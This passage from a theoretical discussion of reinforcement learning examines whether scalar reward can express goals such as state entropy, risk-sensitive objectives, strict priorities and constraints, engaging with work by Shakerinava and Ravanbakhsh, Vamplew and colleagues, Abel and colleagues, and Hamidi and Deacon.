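Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend independence by imagining a coin that has landed but that nobody has looked at. Two options give the same result if the coin landed heads, but one gives a better result if it landed tails. It seems reasonable to choose that option without seeing the coin.

In the fork example, this argument counts against giving anything up for a coin toss. The run is equally lopsided whichever way the coin lands, and it is hard to see why a branch the agent never took should make the run better.

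If the visits of a fleet of robots count together instead, an even mixture means that about half the robots go left and half go right. Both branches happen, so the value of sending one robot left can depend on where the others go. This dependence isn't irrational, but it means that one robot's history isn't enough to judge the outcome.

If we take the histories of the whole fleet as the outcome, independence holds again. For two robots, "one in each room" has a utility of 0.949 and "both in L" has a utility of 0.325. When the designer is unsure which will occur, the expected utility is their ordinary weighted average. The goal therefore fits Sutton's hypothesis if the reward depends on what all the robots do. The expected-occupancy objective is the limit of this goal as the number of independent robots grows.

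### When does memory help?

The table shows what a reward needs to depend on if it is to rank policies by their entropy in every environment.

| The reward may depend on | Entropy of one run | Entropy of the expected occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| current state and action | not in general | not in general |
| the run so far | yes | not in general |
| all runs so far | yes | approximately, with many runs |
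| the policy's own occupancy | yes | yes |

For the single-trial objective, each completed run has a definite value, F(d̂), and a policy's score is the expected value of F(d̂). The goal therefore satisfies the first four axioms. In the earlier hub with two side rooms, suppose the agent has visited the hub, room L and the hub again. The entropy of its visits so far is 0.637. Entering R raises this to 1.040, so the reward for that step is 0.403. Entering L again raises it only to 0.693, for a reward of 0.057. If the agent had visited R first instead of L, the two rewards would be swapped. The reward therefore depends on past visits, which the history-extended MDP includes in the state.

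For the expected-occupancy objective, a single run has no definite value. One reward whose return equals the state entropy is −log d(s), where d is the current policy's occupancy. Under this reward, a run that goes left and stays in L earns 0.949 if the policy goes left half the time, but 0.420 if the policy goes left nine times out of ten. The difference comes from how often the policy would have gone right, not from anything the agent sees or does during the run.

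If rewards could depend on the policy, the hypothesis would have almost no content. A designer could calculate F(d) for the agent's policy and give that amount as the reward at every step, whatever action the agent took. The return would then equal F(d) for any utility, concave or not. The hypothesis would mean only that any score assigned to policies can be used as a reward. The agent would get no information from this reward about which of its actions were good.

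Risk shows why the two kinds of failure should be separated. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between another 0 and 1. Its goal is a high average return with a heavy penalty for variance, so it should choose the opposite of what it received. They attribute the difficulty to γ-indifference and propose to solve it by adding memory to the state. With memory, a reward can make the best policy optimal, but it still can't reproduce the full ranking that their definition requires. Suppose the penalty is five times the variance. A certain return of 1 scores 1, a certain return of 0 scores 0, and an even chance of either scores −0.75. The certain 1 ranks above the certain 0, but mixing each equally with a certain 0 reverses the order, so the goal violates independence too.

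### Would a second number help?

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from the same four axioms and add a condition called memorylessness: the ranking of two possible futures from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. They prove that the utility then has the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + m(t) · u(h),

where m(t) can be any positive number. Every step therefore has a reward and a multiplier. For example, a step that gives a robot a better tool might triple the value of everything it does afterwards. A stronger condition, additivity, sets all the multipliers to 1 and leaves a plain sum of rewards. Under a still stronger condition, only the starting and final states matter, as in chess but not in figure skating.

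They conclude that for some memoryless goals, a sum of rewards is not enough and the agent also needs the multipliers. Bowling and colleagues treat multipliers of up to 1 as discounts, and they count a discounted sum as a "cumulative sum". This difference is mostly bookkeeping, because the environment can track the product of past multipliers and apply it to each new reward, so that the agent receives a plain sum. The multipliers don't help with the entropy of the expected occupancy, because both frameworks assume independence.

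In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) go further and argue for a separate reward for each objective. They were responding to Silver and colleagues, who had suggested that one reward could represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues object that with fixed weights, an agent may never choose some of the best compromises.

Suppose the fork has a third room, M. Room L gives 1 unit of food per step, R gives 1 unit of water, and M gives 0.4 of each, for a return of 0.36 in food and 0.36 in water. With any fixed weights, L or R scores at least 0.45 and M only 0.36, so the agent never chooses M. But if only expected returns count, it shouldn't choose M anyway, because a coin toss between L and R gives an expected return of 0.45 in each. For expected returns, every efficient compromise is optimal under some fixed weights, though other policies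 may tie with it.

The objection is stronger for a single run. The coin toss always leaves the agent with only food or only water, while M provides both. If the agent wants to maximise the smaller of the two amounts on each run, M is the right choice, and no fixed weights select it. A reward with memory could select M if it were given for increases in the smaller total. The agent would need to track both totals, but its reward could still be a single number.

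Strict priorities are a better example of a goal that needs more than one number. Suppose safety always comes first, and speed matters only between equally safe options. No gain in speed can then make up for any increase in the chance of an accident, which violates continuity. Vamplew and colleagues are right that no scalar can represent such a ranking in general, even with memory.

They also point out that animals have several drives and that food becomes more valuable as hunger rises. Changing needs alone don't rule out a scalar reward, because the state can include the level of hunger. Their claim that agents with several rewards can directly optimise any measure of utility is too strong. The right quantities make it possible to state the goal, but finding the best policy may still be intractable.

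Their case against the claim about intelligence is weaker. They accept that a scalar reward is enough for abilities such as learning and imitation. They also accept that evolution produced animals with several drives by optimising a single objective, reproductive fitness. They think it is more practical for designers to build in several objectives than to expect an agent to develop them. That is a reasonable view about engineering, but it doesn't refute Silver and colleagues' hypothesis.

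Vamplew and colleagues also make a safety argument for keeping an agent's objectives separate, which applies even when a single reward could express the goal. If the agent learns policies for different trade-offs between its objectives, a human overseer can see which trade-off it made and select another policy without retraining it. They acknowledge that such oversight might fail with a system much more intelligent than its overseers.

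### Are the axioms too strict?

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) think the field should re-examine three assumptions: the reward hypothesis, the focus on environments instead of agents, and the view of learning as a search for a final solution. They want to abandon the last two but keep a more careful version of the reward hypothesis, with room for other ways to describe goals.

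Their main objection to the axioms is to completeness, which requires that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable in this way, and the same may be true of a walk on the beach and a breakfast. They also note that independence excludes risk-sensitive goals. State entropy adds to their case because the designer can easily compare any two policies by it, so even someone who rejects the idea of incomparable values has a reason to look beyond scalar reward.

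Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, develop both objections using examples from biology. They argue that evolution violates completeness because it produces organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, that nobody can rank on one scale. But this compares different species, and doesn't show that a grasshopper has incomplete preferences about its own future.

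Their argument about independence is closer to the examples on the fork. They concede that a fixed function can combine several drives into one number, so having several drives doesn't refute the reward hypothesis. But body temperature and acidity have lethal limits, so they see such drives as constraints to satisfy rather than quantities to maximise. An animal might try to gather as much food as possible while keeping its risk of death below a set level. The best policy may then be to forage only half the time, chosen at random, and no scalar reward makes that the only optimal policy.

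This follows if the budget limits the expected risk, but it isn't clear that an animal has such a budget. An animal dies at most once, and a large penalty for death would make it cautious without any constraint. A limit on the probability of death makes more sense for someone who manages a population and wants to limit the share of animals that die. As with the fleet of robots, the goal then concerns many lives, and a reward that depends on only one of them can't express it.
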